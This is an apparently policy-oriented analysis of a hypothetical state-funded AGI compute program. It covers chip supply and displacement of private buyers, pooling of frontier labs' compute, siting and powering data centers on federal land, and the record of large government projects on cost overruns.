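Suppose s = 0.2 and d = 0.8. A program that bought 12 gigawatts over three years would need about 8 million H100-equivalents a year, a fifth of what the world bought in 2026. The price would rise by 20%. Manufacturers would make 1.6 million more H100-equivalents a year, and private buyers would buy 6.4 million fewer. So 20% of the program's capacity would be new, and 80% would be taken from private buyers.

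The table keeps d at 0.8 and changes only s. None of these values is a measurement.

| Supply elasticity | New | Displaced | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2.4 | 75% | 25% | 6% |

Private demand may currently be less sensitive to price than a d of 0.8 implies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, and companies growing that fast will pay a lot for chips. If d were only 0.2 and s stayed at 0.2, half the program's chips would be new, but the price would rise by 50%. The program would then cost more but take fewer chips from companies than if d were 0.8.

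The top row describes a priority rating in the short run. If output is fixed, s is zero and every chip the program buys is taken from another buyer, whatever the value of d. A rating also changes which buyers lose chips. When the price rises, the users who value the chips least drop out, but under a rating Nvidia decides which customers to delay, and it could easily choose those with the weakest contracts rather than those with the least valuable work. Since suppliers can't charge extra for a rated order, a rating also weakens the price rise that would encourage them to expand.

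### How fast output has grown

Advanced packaging has responded fastest. The number of wafers TSMC can process each month with CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI chips, rose about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) relays figures for 2026 and 2028 from a Taiwanese news report. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports the 2027 figure from market talk.

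| Year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 (estimate) |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 (market talk) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (plan) |

Packaging capacity can grow this quickly partly because the equipment takes only about seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen, but it still hasn't caught up with demand. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, he said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

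Memory production has been slower to expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the worst shortage moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory during 2025, and projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027. The market for this memory grew from $18 billion to $35 billion in a year, but that increase reflects changes in price as well as higher output.

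Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of leading-edge processor output. Most of the other processors went into phones, computers and networking equipment. A chip designer can therefore get more processors by outbidding a phone maker, whereas extra packaging or memory has to come from another AI buyer or a new production line. Outbidding phone makers adds to the AI industry's capacity but leaves phone buyers with some of the shortage. This is becoming harder to do because Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer manufacturing process, and AI will take a larger share of its output.

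Total factory capacity grows much more slowly. TSMC says its own has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (박 [Park], 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Wei often says that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production, according to SemiWiki. TSMC can sometimes move faster. In its October 2026 earnings call, it announced another factory in Tainan for the first half of 2028 and moved the start of its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027.

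Computing capacity has grown faster than the number of chips because each generation is more powerful. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A state program would also benefit from better designs, but its orders wouldn't bring them sooner.

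We can't calculate s from these growth figures, because prices, expected demand and chip designs all changed together, but the figures do provide a rough timetable. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. So the top row of the elasticity table is a fair guess for the first six months of a program. The middle rows might apply after a year or two, and the last row only after four or five years.

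The year 2027 looks particularly bad for a newcomer. TSMC expects supply to be tighter than in 2026, and many people in the memory industry expect their tightest year yet, according to Han (2026) in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*.

### Would a long commitment bring more factories?

A government promise to buy for several years would probably add the most capacity in memory, where makers have good reason to fear building too much. 박 (Park, 2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, describes the industry's usual cycle, in which demand surges, every maker expands, and prices collapse two or three years later. This happened after 2018 and again in 2023.

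Private customers are already making such promises. Micron has signed 16 "take-or-pay" agreements, most of which run from 2026 through 2030. Customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they don't want it (Fortune, 2026). S&P Global (2026) puts the minimum revenue at $100 billion, backed by about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. Most of the contracts also set a minimum price. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said in August that even at that price the company's gross margin would be far above any previous peak.

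Micron is spending more. In March it forecast capital spending of over $25 billion for its 2026 fiscal year and at least $10 billion more for the next, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). But it made that forecast three months before disclosing the full set of contracts, so the contracts may have made the expansion safer without causing all of it.

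The government could afford similar terms. A gigawatt of Rubin chips has about 256,000 processors, each with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. At Bernstein's October price of $30.60 per gigabyte, the memory would cost a little over $2 billion per gigawatt, or $27 billion for 12 gigawatts. Deposits and guarantees in the same proportion as Micron's would total about $6 billion, roughly 1% of the program's purchase price.

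The contract would reduce displacement only if it paid for production lines that the maker wouldn't otherwise build. A contract for existing output would just shut out another customer, and little of that output is still available. Han reports that long-term agreements cover about 70% of capacity at the two big South Korean makers and 60% at Micron. If those shares also held for high-bandwidth memory alone, an order for a fifth of total output would take more than half of what remained.

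A promise would probably have less effect at TSMC. Wei says he doesn't want to raise prices suddenly by four or five times because his customers couldn't survive it, though Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* points to a smaller rise for packaging. TSMC uses its own demand forecast to decide how much to build, and it discounts what customers tell it. Wei believes each customer is honest about its plans, but he says "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth", since they can't all succeed. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage.

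TSMC expects private customers to fill its factories for the next few years, so a government order wouldn't affect such a forecast over that period. It raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, although he doesn't rule out a dip before then. A state commitment could still persuade TSMC to build more for the years after that.

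Money alone also seems unable to do much about the current memory shortage. According to Epoch AI, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the circuits, but the shortage is still likely to last through 2027. A commitment signed in early 2027 would therefore do little for the program's first 12 gigawatts, though it could help substantially with the next 18 if the government signed it at the start instead of waiting until it needed the chips.

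### What pooling existing chips would gain

Pooling existing chips adds computing power to a project much faster than making new ones, because the existing chips are already running. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. They think this would bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year, even if nobody made extra chips.

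More recent data give a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of the five largest frontier developers was using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
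| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Total | 6.13 million | |

The pooled total is 3.5 times OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, so pooling would equal about eleven months of growth at that rate. This gain would come only once, and afterwards the program could grow only as fast as it got new chips.

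About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. If the other four developers split theirs the same way, the government could pool only the research half, leave the services running, and have 3.5 times OpenAI's research capacity. Shutting down the services as well would raise that to seven times.

Using all of this computing capacity for one training run would be hard because the pool would include chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which need different software, in data centers hundreds of miles apart. Smaller experiments could use separate sites without much trouble. The government would also have to deal with more companies than the five in the table, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers,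 and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

Most of the world's AI chips would still be outside the pool. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025, and all five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. The rest runs systems such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements, smaller developers' language models, and models for biology and robotics. In principle, a state program could get its chips from these users rather than from the frontier companies.

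A state program may not be able to buy chips at scale for much longer without taking them from the companies it is trying to match, because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and expand a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

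### What users and researchers would lose

Revenue gives a rough idea of the cost of displacement. If OpenAI and Anthropic were each on course for 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, they together had about 7 gigawatts in August, when their combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year, or about $15 billion per gigawatt. In the illustrative case above, 80% of the program's first 4 gigawatts would come from private users. At that average, those users would lose about $50 billion of revenue a year.

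The true loss could be well below that. Companies that ran short of chips would cut their least profitable uses first, and Anthropic counts as revenue the share of some sales that goes to cloud companies. But revenue doesn't include what the service is worth to customers beyond what they pay, and OpenAI alone has around a billion users. University groups and small companies would probably be among the first to lose out, because they can't outbid a hyperscaler.

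Pooling would also end the competition between research teams. Better algorithms have been halving the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, with several companies competing to find them. If the halving time rose to twelve months under a single program, the program would fall behind the earlier trend by a factor of 1.4 each year. After about three and a half years, this would cancel the 3.5-fold gain from pooling.

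Supporters could answer that the companies duplicate a lot of each other's work and keep their best methods secret, so a single program might find improvements faster. Nobody has good evidence on whether it would. The calculation shows that pooling makes most sense for someone who expects AGI within two or three years, and is much riskier if AGI takes ten.

### Interest rates and electricians

A program can also reduce private investment by raising interest rates, even if it buys no chips that companies wanted. When the government borrows more, it competes with other borrowers for savings, and rates rise. Economists call this effect crowding out, and it looks small here. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that each additional percentage point of federal debt relative to GDP raises interest rates by about 0.02 percentage points. Borrowing $510 billion over three years would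 add 1.6% of GDP to the debt and about 0.03 points to rates. Even borrowing $1.2 trillion for 30 gigawatts would add less than 0.1 points.

The budget office also estimates that private investment falls by about 33 cents for each extra dollar of deficit. By that estimate, a program that borrowed $170 billion a year would reduce private investment by about $56 billion a year, spread over houses, factories and everything else people invest in. AI companies would bear only part of that reduction, and they would lose far more from the shortage of chips.

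The effect could be larger if the program started while inflation was rising, because the Federal Reserve might raise rates to offset the extra spending. 박 (Park) reports in the article on TSMC that in October 2026 fears of further American rate increases were already pulling down Asian chip shares, and investors worried that AI companies would struggle to finance their plans. Paying for the program with taxes would avoid most of the extra borrowing but leave households and companies with less to spend.

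Construction labor is scarcer than money to invest. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so the supply of skilled workers can't grow much in the first year or two. The program would have to hire people away from private data centers, power plants and other building work, which would raise wages across the industry.

But this problem is smaller when the program's chips would otherwise have gone to companies. A company that loses a gigawatt of chips to the government doesn't need to finish the building that would have held them, and its electricians can work on the government's site instead. The extra demand for labor comes mainly from chips that wouldn't otherwise have been made, which are only a fifth of the program in the illustrative case. Companies with nearly finished buildings and no chips might also lease those buildings to the program, which would save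 it time and workers.

### If private demand fell

This assumes that private customers want every chip that manufacturers can make. In a slump, factories have idle capacity and can raise output without charging more, so s becomes very large and displacement almost disappears. If private orders fell by 30% and the government bought 20% of normal output, its orders would fill two-thirds of the gap, and companies would still get every chip they wanted.

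Such a slump could easily come just after the current expansion. The packaging lines and factories that TSMC is building will greatly increase its output from 2027 and 2028, whether or not private demand has kept up. In past memory cycles, the glut came two or three years after the surge in demand. Take-or-pay contracts would protect memory makers for a while, but their customers would be paying for memory they couldn't use, and many would presumably sell it cheaply to the program.

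Public buying during the slump could also increase the supply of chips for private users in later years. Manufacturers that lose orders cancel new factories and can't restart them quickly when demand returns. Continued government purchases could keep some of those projects going.

The government could prepare for either strong or collapsing private demand by keeping its firm orders for 2027 small and paying for options on output from 2028 onward. The options would give manufacturers some reason to build more if private demand stayed strong, and would let the program buy heavily without displacing other buyers if demand collapsed. But this would delay most of the program's capacity by at least a year, and the program would have further to catch up if companies kept expanding in the meantime.

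## Where could the data centers go, and how would they be powered?

In April 2025 the Energy Department asked companies if they wanted to build AI data centers on its land. It aimed to start construction by the end of that year and operations by the end of 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. The largest resulting project is now expected to have its first 800 megawatts in 2028 and to be finished in 2032. A publicly funded AGI program could choose from the same kinds of sites but would face most of the same delays.

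### What a gigawatt site needs

Land is easy to find. A gigawatt campus with its own power plant needs about a thousand acres, and the Department of Energy has identified about 44,000 acres at Idaho National Laboratory alone (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025).

Electricity is much harder, because the site needs firm power, which is available at any hour. A site cut off from the grid has to keep spare generators, since turbines break down and need maintenance. A site on the grid can share the grid's spare power plants, but the grid operator first has to check that the lines can carry the extra load, and the developer often has to wait for new lines. During training, the chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results, so demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds unless batteries or other equipment smooth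 it out.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat. Removing a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone would take about 10 million gallons of water a day. Closed systems recirculate their water and use far less, but they usually need more electricity for fans and chillers.

The site also needs fiber-optic lines and security to stop people from stealing the model by copying its file. Military bases and nuclear sites already have fences and guards, though these do little against hackers or dishonest employees.

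### One campus or several

A program could put all its chips on one campus of several gigawatts or link smaller sites. When several sites train one model, each works on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange the changes they calculate for the model. Suppose the model consists of 10 trillion numbers of two bytes each, so that a full set of changes is 160 trillion bits. A bundle of fibers carrying 100 trillion bits a second would send it in 1.6 seconds. If the sites calculate for 20 or 30 seconds between exchanges, the links should slow the run only slightly. Google showed that the method works at a much smaller scale when it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023.

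For a government in a hurry, several linked sites are probably a better choice than a single campus. Many more places can spare one gigawatt than five, and a failed transmission line would stop only part of the program. Berg and Ho treat a single site as the hardest case for power. However, a single campus is simpler to run and guard, and each linked site needs its own approvals.

### Federal land since January 2025

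In January 2025, President Biden signed the first order on AI data centers on federal land. Scientific American reported that it required the Energy and Defense departments to lease sites to companies for gigawatt-scale data centers, and required the companies to bring enough new clean power to match their needs. The goal was to have six data centers fully permitted by the end of 2025, three for each department, according to Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025).

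President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with his own, which dropped the climate requirements. The new order offers faster permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and asks the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The next day the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). The department said it might pick partners by the end of the year, but it had not done so for any of the four sites by then.

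| Site | Planned size | Developer | Power | Users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | SB Energy | At least 9.2 GW of new gas; existing grid at first | OpenAI, about 8 GW | First 0.8 GW due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Brookfield | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Not announced | Completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Amentum | About 2 GW, gas and later nuclear | Not announced | Negotiating a lease |
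| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Not set | None named | New sources preferred | Not set | No partner announced |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | About $2 billion | Carlyle | Developer's own supply | Army gets a share | Planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah | About $2 billion | CyrusOne | Developer's own supply | Army gets a share | Planned for fiscal 2029 |

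Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant, wasn't one of the four, but it is the site of the country's biggest data center project on federal land. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Japan is supplying $33.3 billion for the gas plants as part of a trade deal. SB Energy's permit applications suggest that it may put the first buildings on a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby rather than on the federal land (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*).

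Paducah also enriched uranium. Private investors are putting more than $100 billion into the site, but in July the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). At Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site, the National Nuclear Security Administration has chosen Amentum for negotiations but stresses that it has not awarded a lease (NNSA, 2026).

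The other two sites have stalled. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds) reports that the Energy Department received proposals for Oak Ridge but is turning them down while it works on Portsmouth and Paducah. The department expected to choose a developer for Idaho by December 19, 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). But *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) counted only two of the original four sites with named partners in October 2026, and Idaho wasn't one of them.

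In all of these projects, private developers pay for and own the data centers, and the government is only the landlord. It has no firm claim on the computers at Portsmouth. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says only that the campus "could have dedicated support" for research and national security.

In March 2026 the Army began exclusive talks with Carlyle, an investment firm, and CyrusOne, a data center company, which would each build on more than 1,200 acres of Army land and give the Army computing in return, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), citing the *Financial Times*. At $40 billion per gigawatt, a $2 billion project would have about 50 megawatts of capacity. If the $2 billion excludes chips, it might reach 140 to 200 megawatts.

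A state AGI program couldn't get enough computing by trading land for it. Even at $100,000 an acre, a thousand acres would be worth $100 million, enough to buy about 2.5 megawatts of capacity. The government would have to buy the computers or rent them at the market price.

The Army is now offering land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, on 25-year leases. It prefers proposals that pair a data center with a power plant and will reject proposals for a data center alone (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Proposals are due on January 18, 2027, so the Army could still reserve some of this land for a publicly funded program.

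### Where the power could come from

| Source | Approximate cost | First power for a program starting now |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the grid | $0.6 billion a year per gigawatt, plus any new lines | 2028 or 2029 for several hundred megawatts |
| New gas plants | $3.6 billion per gigawatt, plus fuel | Around 2030 or 2031, sooner with priority for turbines |
| Restarted nuclear plants | Federal loans of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for about 0.8 GW each | Soon, but other buyers have contracts for the output |
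| New large reactors | $16 billion per gigawatt at the last US plant | Mid-2030s |
| Batteries | Roughly $1 billion per gigawatt for four hours | One or two years, but they only store power |

(The dates are estimates from current projects. The gas price is the Japanese funding at Portsmouth divided by the planned capacity, and may include some work besides the plants.)

The quickest source is usually an existing grid with spare capacity. OpenAI's first 800 megawatts in Ohio will come mainly from the existing grid, about two years after the company announced the lease. Later stages will need new gas plants and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees transmission between states, to consider ways of connecting large users faster, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America's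 AI Future*.

Gas is the main option for new power, and at Portsmouth it costs more than three times as much per gigawatt as Berg and Ho assumed. At that price, the 18.5 gigawatts their project needs would cost about $67 billion, still less than a tenth of its budget. The wait for turbines would harm the project more than the higher price.

Nuclear plants could supply little of a program's power in its first few years. The Department of Energy has lent $1.52 billion to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan and $1 billion to restart Crane in Pennsylvania, but rural cooperatives have already contracted for the power from Palisades, and Microsoft for the power from Crane. The department also wants to add 5 gigawatts by upgrading existing reactors, but that capacity would be spread across the country. It wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and the two newest reactors at Vogtle,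 in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. TerraPower, which is developing a smaller design, broke ground in Wyoming only in April 2026.

Batteries may get a site connected sooner, though they can't replace a power plant. Most grids run short for only a few hours a year, on the hottest and coldest days, so an operator can more easily accept a new customer that agrees to stop drawing power then. A state program could do this more easily than a company with paying users, because it could pause training. Pausing for a hundred hours would reduce the year's computing by about 1%.

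### Taking power from plants nearby

Berg and Ho suggest that a government could move faster by expanding one of two large private projects, in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts by requisitioning electricity from surrounding plants. They calculate that this would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and that locals "would barely feel the impact" because other regions could fill the gap.

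This plan has a legal problem because Berg and Ho rely on the Defense Production Act, which no longer includes a requisition power. The government could perhaps use a rated order to make a plant sell it electricity ahead of other customers. The Energy Department also has emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to direct where electricity goes, but these exist to relieve shortages, and a court might well object if using them caused a shortage.

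The shares are also too low, because the project would need 14 to 18.5 gigawatts, depending on which chips it uses. That is 7% to 10% of Texas's capacity or 20% to 29% of Pennsylvania's.

Even these percentages understate the effect, because total capacity includes plants that already serve other customers, as well as wind and solar farms that may not be producing when demand peaks. Spare capacity at the peak is a better comparison. PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and all or part of twelve other states, fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target in its December 2025 auction for future capacity. Taking another 9.5 gigawatts for Homer City would more than double that shortfall.

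The national outlook is no better. Lyons-Burt reports that the Energy Department expects plants with 104 gigawatts of capacity to retire by 2030 and 209 gigawatts to replace them, of which only 22 would be firm. The department warned that the risk of outages could rise a hundredfold by then. The risk is probably lower, because that forecast assumes the retirements go ahead and the department has been ordering some old plants to stay open. Even so, there isn't much unused firm power available for a program.

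Customers would also pay. Replacing 9.5 gigawatts at Portsmouth's price would cost about $34 billion, or $500 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, and bills would rise before the new plants opened. In his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, Trump asks technology companies to build, bring or buy their own new power and pay for the lines that deliver it. A state program that took existing plants would not meet that standard.

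It could avoid most of the harm by paying for replacement plants and taking the electricity only outside peak hours. In a region with spare capacity, this would provide a gigawatt or so as a useful stopgap, but far less than a whole program would need.

### What federal land speeds up

Federal ownership helps most with zoning. A local council generally can't block a federal building on federal land. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. These don't apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, but they show how easily a private project could lose its site. A private data center on leased federal land has weaker protection than a government one because it may still be subject to some state and local rules.

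The National Environmental Policy Act covers decisions by federal agencies, so leasing federal land can require an environmental review that a project on private land wouldn't need. Trump's 2025 order tells agencies to use categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of projects from full review, and the White House issued new guidance on them in April 2026, according to the University of Oklahoma's *AI Data Centers and Tribes*. These exclusions may only remove the disadvantage of using federal land, without making review easier than on private land.

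A government that built for itself could also skip the search for a developer, which took eight months at Paducah. It would still need turbines and transformers, which are as scarce for a federal site as for a private one, and it would often need a new interstate gas pipeline. State regulators would usually have to approve new transmission lines and the utility's rates. Former weapons sites also need cleanup. The Energy Department expects the work at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), though developers can build on parts of the site before then.

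A federal project would still face local opposition. Cook cites an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Neighbors can't vote a federal project down, but they can sue, oppose its transmission lines and press their members of Congress to cut its funding.

A program that started on empty land in early 2027 would be lucky to have a gigawatt running by the end of 2028. To match the 12 gigawatts OpenAI plans to have by the end of 2027, it would have to move into data centers that companies have already built or nearly finished.

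## How fast and how close to budget does government build?

To have a gigawatt running by the end of 2028, the government would have to build about as fast as a private company. It has rarely done that on its largest projects. Many federal projects finish close to budget, but a few go so far over that they account for most of the total overrun.

### How often large projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who has held a chair in project management at Oxford, built a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, according to his 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, as quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar plants, 120% for nuclear plants and 238% for nuclear waste storage. Only 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, but those went over by 447%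 on average.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is a fuller source for the IT figures. It covers 5,392 projects finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US federal agencies. The median project matched its cost estimate, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The average was 2.1 times for public projects and 1.4 times for private ones.

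About a tenth of the projects cost more than double their estimates. Above that point the overruns follow a power law, so extreme cases are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. In the fitted curve, a project that has doubled in cost has a (x/2)^−1.3 chance of exceeding x times its estimate, which is 12% for ten times. Above that level, the actual overruns were somewhat worse than the curve predicts. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors think these extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one faulty component can hold up all the rest.

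These projects were mostly small, with a median estimate of $0.7 million. The worst overrun was on workflow software estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The largest estimate was $594 million, about a seventieth of the price of a gigawatt, so the study is weak evidence about very large purchases. It also leaves out cancelled projects, which probably makes the record look better than it was.

Part of a state AGI program would be much easier to build than the average IT project. In its summary of Flyvbjerg's book, the Lowy Institute lists solar farms, power grids, fossil-fuel plants and roads as the easy types of project, and nuclear plants, IT and defense among the hard ones. A data center filled with thousands of identical racks is much like a solar farm. Getting those racks to work as a single computer and writing the training software are closer to IT projects.

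Most of the money would also go to chips, which a supplier sells at a known price. If the building, cooling and power supply cost twice as much as planned, the cost of a gigawatt would rise from $40 billion to about $55 billion. That overrun of roughly 40% is serious, but far smaller than those of the worst IT projects.

### What the critics say

Flyvbjerg's database grew out of a study of 258 transport projects, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, first published in 2002. The study concluded that honest error couldn't explain the low estimates and that lying was the best explanation. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call the choice between error and lying a false one. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reviews a rival explanation, that costs rise because the project changes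 as work goes on.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that the sample is unrepresentative, that outsiders can't check the data, and that the study measures overruns from the budget at the decision to build rather than from the later contract price, which would give smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They concede that the sample is unrepresentative, but argue that well-run projects are more likely to release their figures, so the true overruns are probably larger. They also say many sources shared data only in confidence. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) weren't persuaded, and in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* they blame "methodological artifacts" for the results.

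For a state AGI program, overruns should be measured from the budget at the decision to build, because Congress would vote on that number. The dispute about what causes overruns matters less, because the program would have to change its plans every time a new chip came out and could easily overrun even if everyone involved was honest. The complaint that the data is secret is fair, but a separate dataset also shows frequent overruns. pv magazine (2025) reports that Boston University researchers found cost overruns in more than 60% of 662 energy projects.

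None of this proves that governments build worse than companies. According to the 2002 study, its data can't settle that question, and the 2022 study found no significant difference between federal agencies and private firms in how extreme overruns are distributed.

### NASA, nuclear sites and weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, regularly reviews the agencies most likely to run a program like this.

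| Agency | Projects | Cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2026 | 18 in development | $4.7 billion over, in total | 14 years late, in total |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, June 2025 | 28 in design or construction | $4.8 billion over, in total | 30 years late, in total |
| Pentagon, 2026 | 72 weapons programs with cost data | 46 rose in cost, by $122 billion | 11 years on average to a first usable version |

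(The nuclear overruns cover only projects with an approved budget and schedule. The Pentagon's schedule average covers 43 programs that have reached a first usable version.)

As in the IT data, a few projects account for much of NASA's overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that most projects had no new delay or overrun in the past year, while the Orion crew capsule caused almost three-quarters of the total overrun. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 projects caused almost half of all overruns since 2009. NASA's most expensive and urgent projects do worst, and an AGI program would be both expensive and urgent.

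The nuclear agency's record is more worrying for a program on Energy Department land, which would probably use some of the same officials and contractors. Its cost overruns grew from $2.1 billion to more than double that in about two years, and its combined delays grew from 9 years to 30, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026).

Weapons are the slowest of the three. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that 17 programs still in progress expect to take just over 12 years on average. The Pentagon's faster route is meant to deliver within five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 depended on immature technology. The Air Force spent 13 years and over $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) partly blames a budget process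 that requires programs to secure long-term funding before anyone knows what the military will need.

### Five late projects and a fast one

| Project | First estimate | Final or latest cost | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Webb Space Telescope | About $1.6 billion | $8.8 billion | 7 years | New technology, assembly mistakes |
| Space Launch System and its ground equipment | Not given | $3.6 billion over plan | 4 years | Trouble building the rocket's main stage |
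| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laser | $1.1 billion | $3.5 billion | About 7 years | Weak management, underestimated assembly work |
| ITER, an international fusion reactor | About €5 billion | Over €20 billion | About 18 years | Work split among many countries, faulty parts |
| Sentinel, a nuclear missile | About $78 billion | At least $141 billion | Several years | New silos, late software |

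Friedemann gives Webb's final cost and overrun, from which the first estimate can be calculated. The figures for the rocket and its ground equipment come from GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024). All of these projects continued despite their overruns, unlike the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993.

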